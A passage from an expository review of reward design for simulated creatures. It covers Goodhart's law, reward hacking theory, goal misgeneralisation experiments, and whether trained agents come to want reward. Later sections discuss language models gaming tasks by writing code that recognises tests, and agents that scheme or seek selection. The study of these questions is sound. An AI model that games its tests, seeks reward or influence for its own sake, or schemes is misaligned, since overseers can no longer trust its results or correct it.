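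With a compass, mining appeared in all four runs at each of the three largest world sizes, in three of four runs on a 128 by 128 grid, and in two of four on a 64 by 64 grid. Without a compass, it appeared in only one beach run, at the largest size. For mining on the beach, that run is the only evidence for Bejjani and colleagues' claim that some behaviours emerge only in sufficiently large worlds. There is much better evidence that size makes mining more reliable. In a further set of 192 runs, populations on the larger of two grids discovered mining about six times as fast and died out at about one twenty-fifth of the rate. Larger populations produce more mutants and are less likely to be wiped out by bad luck.

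On a 512 by 512 grid of open water, populations that could see the squares around them averaged about 16,300 creatures, compared with 7,300 for blind populations. The sighted creatures attacked each other about a third as often, but killed about twice as many creatures per attack. Nobody rewarded foraging or hunting in these worlds, so neither behavior needs a reward function to appear.

### What learning adds and what the search costs

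The hungry-thirsty experiment fits Robson's division of labour, in which selection sets what an animal values and learning fills in the local details. Drinking helped every agent, but food and water could be placed in the corners in 12 ways, so each agent had to learn where the water was. Bejjani and colleagues' creatures have neither learning nor memory and depend on rules that work for every generation. On an island, a creature with a compass can always reach water by walking straight east or west, and all four populations survived. Around a lake, no such simple rule works, and two of four populations died out.

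Learning also reduces how much must evolve through selection. Kanagawa and Doya's creatures needed only two good numbers to pass on a taste for food, and their networks learned how to get it. Each of Bejjani and colleagues' creatures inherits between 10,000 and 25,000 numbers, and almost any change in behaviour has to come from random changes to them. But a learner starts life incompetent, while a creature that inherits a working network can forage from birth, which matters when lives are short or early mistakes are fatal.

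None of these studies ran the same world both with and without learned rewards, so none directly measures which approach is better. In the closest comparison, by Abrantes and colleagues, families that learned from a kinship reward quickly displaced families produced by an evolutionary algorithm, but the researchers wrote that reward by hand.

Searching for rewards takes a lot of computation because testing a single reward function requires at least one whole life, and usually many. If Singh and colleagues tried all 54,000 reward functions for the boxes in 200 environments each, with lives of 10,000 steps, they needed about 108 billion steps for each setting of the learning algorithm. Kanagawa and Doya's simulations used about 1.4 billion creature-steps to evolve two numbers, and each simulation took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. Bejjani and colleagues' largest worlds used roughly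 100 billion creature-steps and took about 10 hours on a newer processor.

Selecting rewards by survival can take thousands of lifetimes, which is manageable in small simulated worlds but would be impractical on robots. A designer could instead run the search in simulation and give the resulting reward function to a robot, which would then need to learn only the details of its own surroundings. But the reward will be right only if the simulated worlds have the same dangers and the same links between food and survival as the real one.

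## How far a proxy drifts from the goal under pressure

A reward, whether a designer writes it or evolution finds it, can become a worse measure of its aim as agents get better at collecting it. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, warning that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces that wording to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. For a simulated forager, the measure might be meals and the aim survival.

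### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failures come from noise in the score. Suppose a designer tests 1,000 creatures for a day and keeps the ones that eat most. Some are good foragers and some were lucky. If skill accounts for three quarters of the variance in meals and luck for the rest, a creature that ate 20 meals more than average owes only about 15 of them to skill. The top scorer is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failure as the easiest kind to beat, because a designer who knows how noisy a score is can allow for it.

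In an extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. Yoshida's creature becomes safer as its battery charges from 20 units to 60. A designer who had seen only that range might reward charge without limit and produce creatures that overcharge and die.

Causal failures happen when acting on a measure breaks the link that made it informative. Healthy creatures might move more and live longer, so movement predicts a long life. If the designer then rewards movement, sick creatures will also move more and waste energy they need.

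An adversarial failure requires another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the possibly legendary story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them. Foragers face a similar problem in nature. *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness* (Teichmann, Alonso and Broom, 2015) models a predator whose prey includes brightly coloured toxic animals and harmless mimics that it cannot tell apart by sight. The mimics benefit from the warning colours without the burden of being toxic.

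The failure of a food reward in the patch world is mainly extremal. A creature needs one meal every 20 steps to replace the energy it uses, and eating more often lengthens its life only up to that rate. The only way to get more than one meal every ten steps is to enter the rich patch.

### Meals, survival and offspring

How far a food reward leads a patch-world creature away from the goal depends on the discount factor. The table gives the discounted value of a life in each patch, counting the safe patch as a tenth of a meal per step. A creature in the rich patch eats at every step, so the number of meals it eats equals the number of steps it lives.

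| Discount factor | Safe patch, in meals | Safe patch, in living steps | Rich patch, in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 0.9999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 |

A creature that learns from living steps chooses the safe patch in every row. A creature that learns from meals chooses the rich patch in the first two. At 0.99 it prefers the rich patch by five to one, although it will die young there. The two patches are worth the same number of meals when

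0.1/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − 0.99γ),

which gives a discount factor of about 0.9989. Above that, food and survival favour the same patch. A designer could therefore fix the problem by making the creature more patient, but it would have to be very patient. At 0.9989, a meal about 620 steps away still counts for half as much as a meal now. Rarer dangers require even more patience. If the risk in the rich patch were 0.1% per step instead of 1%, the threshold would rise to about 0.9999.

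The outcome is different if the aim is reproduction, as it was for the creatures that split after every fifty meals. Suppose each meal gives a creature a 10% chance of producing a child. In the rich patch, each creature then has 0.1 births and a 0.01 risk of death per step, so the population doubles about every 8 steps. In the safe patch, each has 0.01 births and no risk of death, so doubling takes about 70 steps. Selection would favour the rich patch until the risk of death there exceeded 9% per step, at which point creatures would live for only about 11 steps.

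The short-term food reward led agents to the right patch for reproduction, while the survival reward led them to the wrong one. Survival is also a proxy for reproduction, so we can measure how far the food reward drifts only after specifying whether it is meant to track survival or reproduction.

Crowding can reverse the result again, because survival is a much better proxy for reproduction in a full world than in an empty one. If lack of space prevents nine in ten births in both patches, births in the rich patch only just replace deaths, while the population of the safe patch still grows by 0.1% per step.

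Biologists have not settled how food relates to reproduction in real animals either. Teichmann and colleagues point out that foraging models assume fitness rises with reward, although the general relationship has yet to be established. Their own model assumes a stable predator population and calculates how much energy each prey animal must provide to sustain it. That amount is higher when prey is rare, toxic or slow to handle. But they measure fitness in energy rather than surviving offspring, so the model cannot show how closely food tracks reproduction.

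### When a reward cannot be gamed

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the real aim but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated when this is possible. Let J₁ be a policy's expected discounted total under the proxy and J₂ its total under the true reward. They call the pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

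J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

An agent could score higher on the proxy while getting worse at the real task. With a discount factor of 0.99, a food reward is hackable in this sense with respect to survival, because it ranks the patch that is worse for survival above the other patch.

Leaving something out of a reward can be harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse result above a better one, but a proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning it alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

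The two-room proxy is safe only because the robot chooses from a short list of options. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can also act at random, with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value, which is a useless case.

The argument is simplest for creatures that can toss a weighted coin at birth to choose a policy for life. Suppose one policy is best by both the proxy and the real aim, and another is worst by both. (If there are no such policies, the proxy is already hackable.) Tossing the right coin between these two gives any average score in between. Suppose a third policy does as well on the proxy as a coin with a 60% chance of picking the best policy, but only as well as a 40% coin on the real aim. A 50% coin does worse than this policy on the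 proxy but better on the real aim, so the proxy ranks them wrongly. To avoid this, every policy must match the same coin on both the proxy and the real aim, which means that the two rank all policies alike.

Adding one of Ng and colleagues' potential-based rewards passes this test, but adding a flat bonus for each meal generally fails it. The theorem also applies to policies that already score well on the proxy, so considering only those policies does not help.

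The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a food reward counts as hackable even if the only survival strategy it undervalues is one that no creature would ever discover. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that hackability does not show whether an agent's final policy does good or harm.

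Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict definition, which compares the agent with a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and calls such a proxy hackable if the best policy for it does worse on the true reward than the reference does. This is closer to what a designer cares about, but the result depends heavily on the choice of reference. A food-maximising creature that lives for 100 steps in the rich patch does better than one that never finds food and starves after 60, but worse than one that wanders between the two patches, spending half its time in each, and lives for about 200.

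### Why performance can rise and then fall

Optimising a proxy often helps at first. Suppose the safe patch has closed and a creature divides its time between the rich patch and barren ground, and moving between them uses no extra food. If it starts with 60 units and never visits the patch, it starves at step 60. One visit every 35 steps extends its average life to about 99 steps, and one every 20 steps extends it to 2,000, because the creature no longer starves and seldom faces the danger. More frequent visits bring in more food but shorten its average life, to 1,000 steps with a visit every ten steps and 100 with a visit every step.

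Each visit carries the same risk, so a creature that never starves can expect about 100 meals in its lifetime however it spaces them. But any discounting makes it want them sooner, so it learns to stay in the patch.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often true reward falls in this way in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They generated small artificial worlds, including grids, cliff edges and branching trees, each with a random true reward. They made proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of a second random reward, then optimised each proxy under gradually increasing pressure. The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and true reward ended below an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they mixed the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often a sensible food reward would fail.

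They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. A reward is a direction, and a policy scores well if it lies far along that direction. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, because an agent that spends more time in one state has less for the others. A policy that starts inside the solid can move straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

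This suggests a rule for stopping in time. Write R₁ for the proxy, ηᵢ for the agent's point after i stages of training and θ for the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop at the first stage where

(J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖,

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy, ignoring any part of it that no policy can affect. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.) The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops once that gain falls below half of what it was at the start. The agent is then moving at more than 60 degrees to the proxy, and a true reward another 30 degrees away could be falling.

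The rule prevented every fall in the true reward in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This happened because the rule is based on the worst true reward within the angle, and the actual reward would often have kept rising. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

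Karwowski and colleagues also found that the problem was less severe for shortsighted agents, which seems to contradict the patch world, where impatience caused it. Much of the difference comes from how the loss is measured, because they discount the true reward by the same factor as the proxy. By that measure, a food-maximising creature in the patch world loses 8% of its possible living steps at a discount factor of 0.9, 50% at 0.99, and about 90% just below the threshold of 0.9989, above which the loss disappears. The creature actually lives for 100 steps on average in all three cases.

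Research on large language models describes a similar rise and fall. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy score indicates real quality early in training but becomes unreliable when the model produces outputs outside the familiar range. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how a proxy can do harm even if nobody games it. If a bad output scores above the learner's starting average but below the best output, the learner can stall near the bad one. A forager that gets a small reward for chewing bark might keep chewing it and take far longer to discover fruit, although fruit earns a larger reward.

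### One learner or many candidates

An agent that learns only from a proxy cannot tell when the proxy diverges from the goal. Better learning makes the agent exploit errors in the proxy more thoroughly, and the change can be sudden. Skalse and colleagues mention the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running body that learned to turn cartwheels after researchers improved its training. It beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

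Selection among many creatures can widen or close the gap, depending on the criterion. Suppose a designer starts with 500 creatures in each patch and, after 100 steps, keeps the 100 living creatures that have eaten most. About 183 creatures in the rich patch are still alive, with 100 meals each, while those in the safe patch have had only ten. All 100 winners come from the rich patch. They survived by luck, and almost certainly none of them will last another 1,000 steps. If the designer instead waits until step 1,000 and keeps every creature still alive, all of them will come from the safe patch.

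None of these creatures had to understand the flaw in the measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems, where keeping the outputs with high scores can be enough to make a rare error common. The same applies to a filter on storage space like that of Dodgson and colleagues. Selection corrects a bad reward only if the reward affects which creatures survive or reproduce, as it did when Bailey's creatures lost their taste for useless coins. In an uncrowded world, selection would also remove a preference for safety that the designer wanted to keep.

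How much harm a designer does by keeping only the top scorers depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the goal plus an error and examine what happens to the goal among candidates that score above an ever higher cut-off. They assumed that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption and added a "benign" category. If the goal itself rarely takes extreme values, the possible outcomes include these:

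| Errors in the measure | Effect on the goal as the cut-off rises | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Very large errors are extremely rare, and the goal varies more than the error | It keeps improving, although its correlation with the measure disappears | Benign |
| Some errors are enormous and unrelated to the goal | It stops improving | Weak |
| Some errors are enormous and occur mostly where the goal is low | It falls to its minimum | Strong |

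Ordinary luck in foraging belongs in the first row, while a bug in the simulator could belong in the last. Suppose a bug gives creatures standing still in one corner a one-in-a-million chance at each step of receiving credit for 10,000 meals. A designer who tests a hundred creatures will probably never see this happen, but one who tests many millions will find that the top scorers all stood in the corner, so a larger search makes the result worse.

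In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, doubling the cut-off can divide the expected value of the goal by four. The goal falls faster when enormous errors are rarer, which is the reverse of what happens when errors are unrelated to the goal. They proved this for only one pair of distributions, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

### Whether many proxies limit the harm

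John and colleagues argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2024 that proxy failure is an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems. One of their examples was the brain, whose ways of making decisions are proxies for evolutionary fitness and fail when people abuse drugs or overeat.

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue in one of the replies, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, that a varied and changing set of proxies limits the damage. The hypothalamus contains separate circuits for goals such as feeding, drinking and mating. Each goal is a poor proxy for fitness, but together they track fitness better when an animal balances them than when it pursues one to excess. On this view, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on a single goal.

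Kurth-Nelson and colleagues apply the same idea to populations. They imagine evolving agents whose fitness depends on playing rock-paper-scissors against each other. If every agent always plays rock, a mutant that always plays paper takes over, then one that always plays scissors, and the population keeps cycling through the three strategies without improving. In a diverse population, no such simple strategy can win, so agents have to find a better one.

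Using several proxies helps when their errors are independent. In the earlier example, a creature that ate 20 meals more than average in one day was really about 15 meals better. If it averaged 20 more over four days, with each day's luck independent, it would be about 18.5 meals better. But proxies can also leave out the same thing, as with separate drives for food, water and warmth, none of which would account for the danger in the rich patch. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues support their argument with examples and do not test how many proxies are enough or how different they must be.

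*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents a method that trains the agent against a set of plausible proxies instead of just one. Each proxy must correlate well enough with the true reward, and the designer still has to judge how strong that correlation is.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) agrees that maximising a proxy often does harm, but disputes a well-known account of when. The account comes from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which an agent has limited resources and its proxy leaves out some features of the world. For example, a creature might divide its time between feeding and watching for predators, while its reward counts only meals. If it maximises the reward, it will stop watching altogether, because it could always get more food by feeding instead.

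Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claimed that, under a mathematical condition called compactness, optimising a proxy that leaves out a feature the designer values must eventually reduce the true value. Neth replies that it does so only if the neglected feature can fall far enough. In one of his examples, the true value is x + y, the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below 0. An agent that maximises x alone ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. The true value is then about 4.25, down from 6 if both features started at 3, but up from 4 if both started at 2.

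Compactness also rules out any aim with a lowest possible value. This excludes survival, one of the most obvious aims for a simulated creature, because the chance of survival cannot fall below zero.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has more than the minimum of some feature that the proxy ignores. An agent that maximises the proxy then cannot reach a best state, though it may still improve on where it started. Actual Balance holds if some ignored feature is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. Where predators are common, a creature that now spends a tenth of its time watching for them would probably be worse off if it never watched, however much it ate, so Actual Balance would hold. It would probably not hold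 where there are no predators.

Neth thinks that using several proxies doesn't fully solve the problem, because all of them may miss something hard to measure. He considers the more modest remedy of stopping optimisation when the true value starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy. But he doubts that people can usually tell when this happens, since they use proxies because the true value is hard to measure, and the harm may appear late.

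These doubts matter less in a simulation, where the designer can count every death. A designer could train creatures on food, which gives a quick signal, and regularly check how long they live. In the patch world, the designer would see the problem within a few hundred steps, because most creatures in the rich patch would be dead. If the risk of death were 0.1% per step, about 74% would still be alive after 300 steps, and the designer would need longer runs to see how much the food reward was shortening their lives.

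## What agents come to want

A designer can count the deaths in a simulation but can't directly measure what the creatures want. Suppose a patch-world creature has learned from a reward of 1 per meal and now eats whenever it can. It might want to get food, to stay alive, to receive reward, or just to be near the light that marked the feeder during training. As long as these things occur together, all four motives produce the same behaviour, so the designer can't tell them apart by watching the creature in its training world.

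### A test for the patch world

The designer has to separate the four things, as Lloyd Morgan did when he withheld the ducklings' water. Suppose that during training every feeder with food in it had a red light above it. The designer now switches learning off, so that the creature can't learn from the test, and offers it three choices. The table shows what it would choose under each motive.

| Choice | Wants the light | Wants food | Wants survival | Wants reward |
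|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry creature: empty feeder with a light, or full feeder without one | Light | Food | Food | Food |
| Full creature: food with a 1% risk of death, or a safe empty square | No preference | Food | Safe square | Food |
| Hungry creature: food that brings no reward, or a button that brings reward but no food | No preference | Food | Food | Button |

No two columns are the same, so the three choices together identify the motive. The risky meal is informative because the creature is full, so eating would not help it survive. A creature that wants food should still accept the risk. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future in the safe patch is worth about 10 meals, so a 1% chance of death reduces its expected total by a tenth of a meal, while eating adds one meal.

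A creature with no preference would pick the light about half the time. It would pick it in 15 or more of 20 trials only about 2% of the time, so 20 trials are enough to reveal a strong preference. The designer should also test several creatures that started training with different random networks, because they may have learned to want different things.

The choices reveal a motive only if the creature knows what each option does. A creature that has never met the danger may walk into it out of ignorance. The reward button is harder to test, because a creature that has never pressed it cannot know that it brings reward, but letting the creature press it while learning is on will strengthen the habit of pressing. In many simulations, the reward goes only to the learning algorithm and not to the creature's network, so the creature cannot detect it once learning is off. It is therefore fairly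 easy to find out whether a simple creature wants food or the light, but much harder to find out whether it wants reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of this kind on agents that play simple video games. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. An agent that merely gets stuck or falls into a pit has failed differently, because it has lost its skill.

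In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the game. The levels vary, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often hit it by accident, so the result needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could easily come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible, and their agents hit it slightly more often than that, so the coin may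 have weakly attracted them.

To find out whether the agents wanted to move right or to reach the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. But these agents had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so it isn't clear that the agent as a whole wanted any one thing.

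They also tried to define when an agent has a goal. Their method compares two explanations of the agent's path, that it was heading for a particular place or that it was following fixed habits. In a small grid, the first explanation had a probability above 99.9% for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, but only about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and failed when it started somewhere else. The calculation requires a list of every possible goal, which is easy to write for a small grid but infeasible for most other worlds.

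Maze experiments show how arbitrary the learned goal can be. Agents that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward they were trained on was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape.

The other experiment is closer to the case of food and survival. Agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by collecting every key it could find. When Langosco and colleagues instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Keys, like food, were valuable only for what they made possible, but the agents seem to have come to want them for their own sake, probably because keys were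 more frequent than rewards and accompanied them throughout training.

### When the telling cases are rare

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level and then learned to find it anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where agents looked for cheese in a corner, the cheese's position had to vary over a fairly large area before the agents stopped heading for the corner.

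The patch world shows why very rare exceptions don't help to correct a wrong goal. Suppose one in every 1,000 lit feeders is empty. A creature that follows the lights loses only 0.1% of its meals, so training for the best average score does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the theorem assumes that training stops at some policy within ε of the best average score. If the right and wrong goals call for different behavior in a fraction of levels no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the wrong goal everywhere.

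Their alternative looks at regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent gets. For a policy π on a level θ, with V as the expected score, this is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A second program searches for levels where the regret is high, and the agent trains on those. In the patch world, it would keep presenting the creature with empty feeders under red lights until the creature stopped going to them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret will also be within ε of the best score in new conditions, provided the search could have included those conditions.

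Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first kind and usually on a dish in the second, and the third kind had keys and chests. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the right goal only when levels that separated that goal from the proxy made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish mazes. With every method based on regret, 1% was enough in the corner mazes. The most advanced of these methods also edited levels to make similar ones. When it was given the best possible score for each level, the mouse learned the right goal at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

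A designer rarely knows the best possible score. When the same method estimated that score from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest mazes. Agents seldom scored well by luck on levels with few chests, so the estimates were poor and misdirected the search.

This approach also assumes that the reward is right in the rare cases. A food reward can teach a creature to want food rather than a red light, because it distinguishes the two. But if the designer rewards only food, the creature won't learn to want survival instead. A harder search would then produce a creature that pursues food more reliably, including food that is likely to kill it.

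### Survival in Minecraft

Most of these agents lived in mazes or on a single track. Minecraft is a much richer test because players gather materials, make tools, find food and have to survive monsters that come out at night. One group of researchers tested whether an agent trained there to collect things would learn to look after itself. They started with a network of about half a billion parameters that had been trained first on videos of people playing and then, through practice, to make a diamond pickaxe.

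In the experiment, the agent earned 1 point for common items such as wood, 5 for items such as coal and 25 for rare materials. It earned nothing for eating, building a shelter or avoiding damage. The researchers hoped it would learn to survive anyway, because a dead agent collects nothing. It gathered materials well but never learned to eat or build shelters, and it kept dying of hunger or at night.

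In another experiment, the agent did learn to avoid monsters, drowning and falls, and it behaved differently by day and by night. Its reward was mostly for exploring, although the researchers call it a survival agent. Staying alive earned 0.0002 points per step, or 2 points for 10,000 steps, the same as discovering one new small area. Discovering a new type of landscape earned 100 points. The agent lost points for taking damage and 300 points for dying.

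The researchers also changed the environment by starting 70% of games at night. Agents had been dying more often at night and restarting in daylight, so they saw too little of the night to learn from it. A survival reward can create this kind of bias in any world that restarts after a death, because the agent spends the least time in the most dangerous conditions.

The experiments suggest that an agent may not learn to survive as a means to another goal, even when surviving would help it reach that goal. They are weak evidence of what the agent wanted. An agent that starves may not care whether it lives, or it may never have learned that eating helps. This network had hardly any experience of managing food or shelter, and the researchers did not test motivation systematically.

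In a third experiment, the researchers rewarded the agent in stages for collecting what it needed to make an iron sword. It made no useful progress, and they suggest that it was still pursuing a goal of its own from its earlier training. A simpler explanation is that it rarely came across the new rewards by chance. The method also penalised the agent for departing from its earlier behaviour. The researchers varied this penalty widely, but the agent either kept its old habits or wandered at random, as one would expect if it had almost no rewards to learn from.

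### Whether agents come to want reward

Some AI safety researchers think that reward strengthens whatever produced the behaviour that came before it, and they see no general reason for reward itself to become the agent's goal. Many people have assumed instead that a trained agent must want reward, as the word suggests, and that a sufficiently intelligent one would seize control of whatever supplies it.

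The argument applies best to policy-gradient methods, which directly make an action more or less likely depending on its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it.

Suppose a creature walks towards a red light because its network links "light ahead" to "move forward". It finds a meal, the return is positive, and the algorithm strengthens the link. None of this requires the creature to have any idea of reward. Training favours creatures that get more reward, but if the light always comes with reward, it favours creatures that seek the light as much as those that seek reward itself. The CoinRun agents fit this account well, since they learned to run right and largely ignored the coin that had earned them points.

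An agent that understands its own training may even have a reason to avoid a reward. Suppose a creature that wants food learns that pressing a button would bring a large reward and so turn it into a creature that only presses buttons. It would then eat less, so the creature has a reason to leave the button alone. People avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason, even when they expect to enjoy them. A learning algorithm is guaranteed to find the most rewarding behaviour only if the agent keeps trying everything, and an agent with other goals may choose not to.

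This account is less convincing for agents that choose actions by predicting reward. A planner that compares the rewards it expects from different plans, like Singh and colleagues' bird, comes close by design to wanting reward. An agent that stores estimates of future reward is an intermediate case, because it picks the action with the highest estimate, but that estimate can be attached to the wrong thing. The CoinRun critic, for example, assigned a high value to the wall regardless of the coin.

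Language models are another difficult case. A simulated forager starts with no concept of reward, so training cannot strengthen thoughts about reward. A language model has read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and if it sometimes reasons about how its answer will score, training can strengthen that reasoning. Supporters of the original argument have conceded this, but they still distinguish a model that games its task, for example by writing code that recognises the tests, from one that wants reward for its own sake. Both motives could produce the same code, so the many examples of such cheating don't show which motive a model has.

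### Why reward-seeking might spread across tasks

The best reason to expect reward-seeking is that it could be useful in every training world. An agent trained in a single world that rewards reaching a red light can learn to go to the light. If it trains in 1,000 worlds that reward different things, it needs either 1,000 separate habits or one general habit of working out what earns reward and doing it. Training in every world could strengthen the general habit, while each separate habit gets practice in only one.

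A toy model makes this more precise. Let p be the fraction of attempts in which an agent reasons about reward, a its average score when it does, and b its average score when it relies on local habits. Its expected score is

pa + (1 − p)b.

The model describes p, a and b with S-shaped curves, so each can change only slowly near 0 or 1. Training that follows the slope of the expected score pushes p upwards with strength p(1 − p)(a − b) and the local skill b upwards with strength (1 − p)b(1 − b).

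Suppose reasoning about reward is rare but helpful, with p = 0.001, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. The push towards reward-seeking is about 0.0002, and the push towards better local skill is about 0.24, or 1,200 times as strong. In a single world, local habits will probably catch up and remove the advantage of reward-seeking before it becomes common. But if reward-seeking carries over perfectly between worlds and local skill doesn't carry over at all, the push towards reward-seeking is multiplied by the number of worlds, so with 1,200 worlds the two pushes start out equal. In simulations of the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more worlds it takes for reward-seeking to win.

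The result depends on assumptions that favour reward-seeking. An agent that has worked out what earns reward may still be unable to do it, as when a creature knows it should eat but not where the food is. Skills unrelated to reward, such as arithmetic, also carry over between tasks. Nobody has yet measured the model's main quantities in a real training run, so the model explains how reward-seeking could arise but not how likely it is.

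### Wanting to be selected

Reward is only one thing a successful agent might want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 account of AI systems, places the desire for reward in a wider family of motives called fitness-seeking, centred on doing well by whatever criterion training or evaluation applies. It treats scheming as a separate family. The table compares three kinds of fitness-seeker with a schemer, each imagined as a patch-world creature clever enough to understand its situation.

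| Motive | What the creature would want |
|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | The highest total reward in its current trial |
| Return on the action | The highest return for the action it is taking now |
| Influence | To be among the creatures that the designer keeps and uses, even if that costs reward |
| Scheming | Some further goal, with being kept only as a means to it |

The first two motives can be impossible to tell apart in training. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of a task. Without discounting, every action then has the same return as the whole episode, so an agent that wanted only the return on its current action would behave exactly like one that wanted a high score for the whole task.

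Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" that could separate wanting reward from wanting influence. The designer tells the agent truthfully that it can set its own reward as high as it likes, and that the designer might not use that reward afterwards. An agent that wants reward in the current episode should accept, while one that wants influence should refuse. This avoids the difficulty with the patch-world button, because the designer can tell a language model what the button does without first training the model to press it. But the agent may not believe the offer, and if designers train agents on such tests, the agents may learn to distrust them.

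Redwood Research gives two reasons why training might favour fitness-seeking. First, a single goal that applies in every situation is simple, and training can strengthen it in all of them. Second, a schemer has to keep reasoning from its further goal to the need to do well. This extra reasoning doesn't change its behaviour during training, so the reasoning might fade away and leave an agent that wants selection as an end in itself.

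Experiments have not yet tested these arguments about which motives would be simple and successful. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise and expects any real ones to have mixed motives. It does report signs of something like reward-seeking in current models. A collection of narrower habits could do equally well in training, as running right did for the CoinRun agents.

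### What human evolution can show

Humans are the most familiar example of selection producing unexpected wants. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives, a measure biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. It produced people who want things such as food, sex and company, and who rarely think about copying their genes. Langosco and colleagues use the example to illustrate how a demanding goal gives rise to simpler substitutes.

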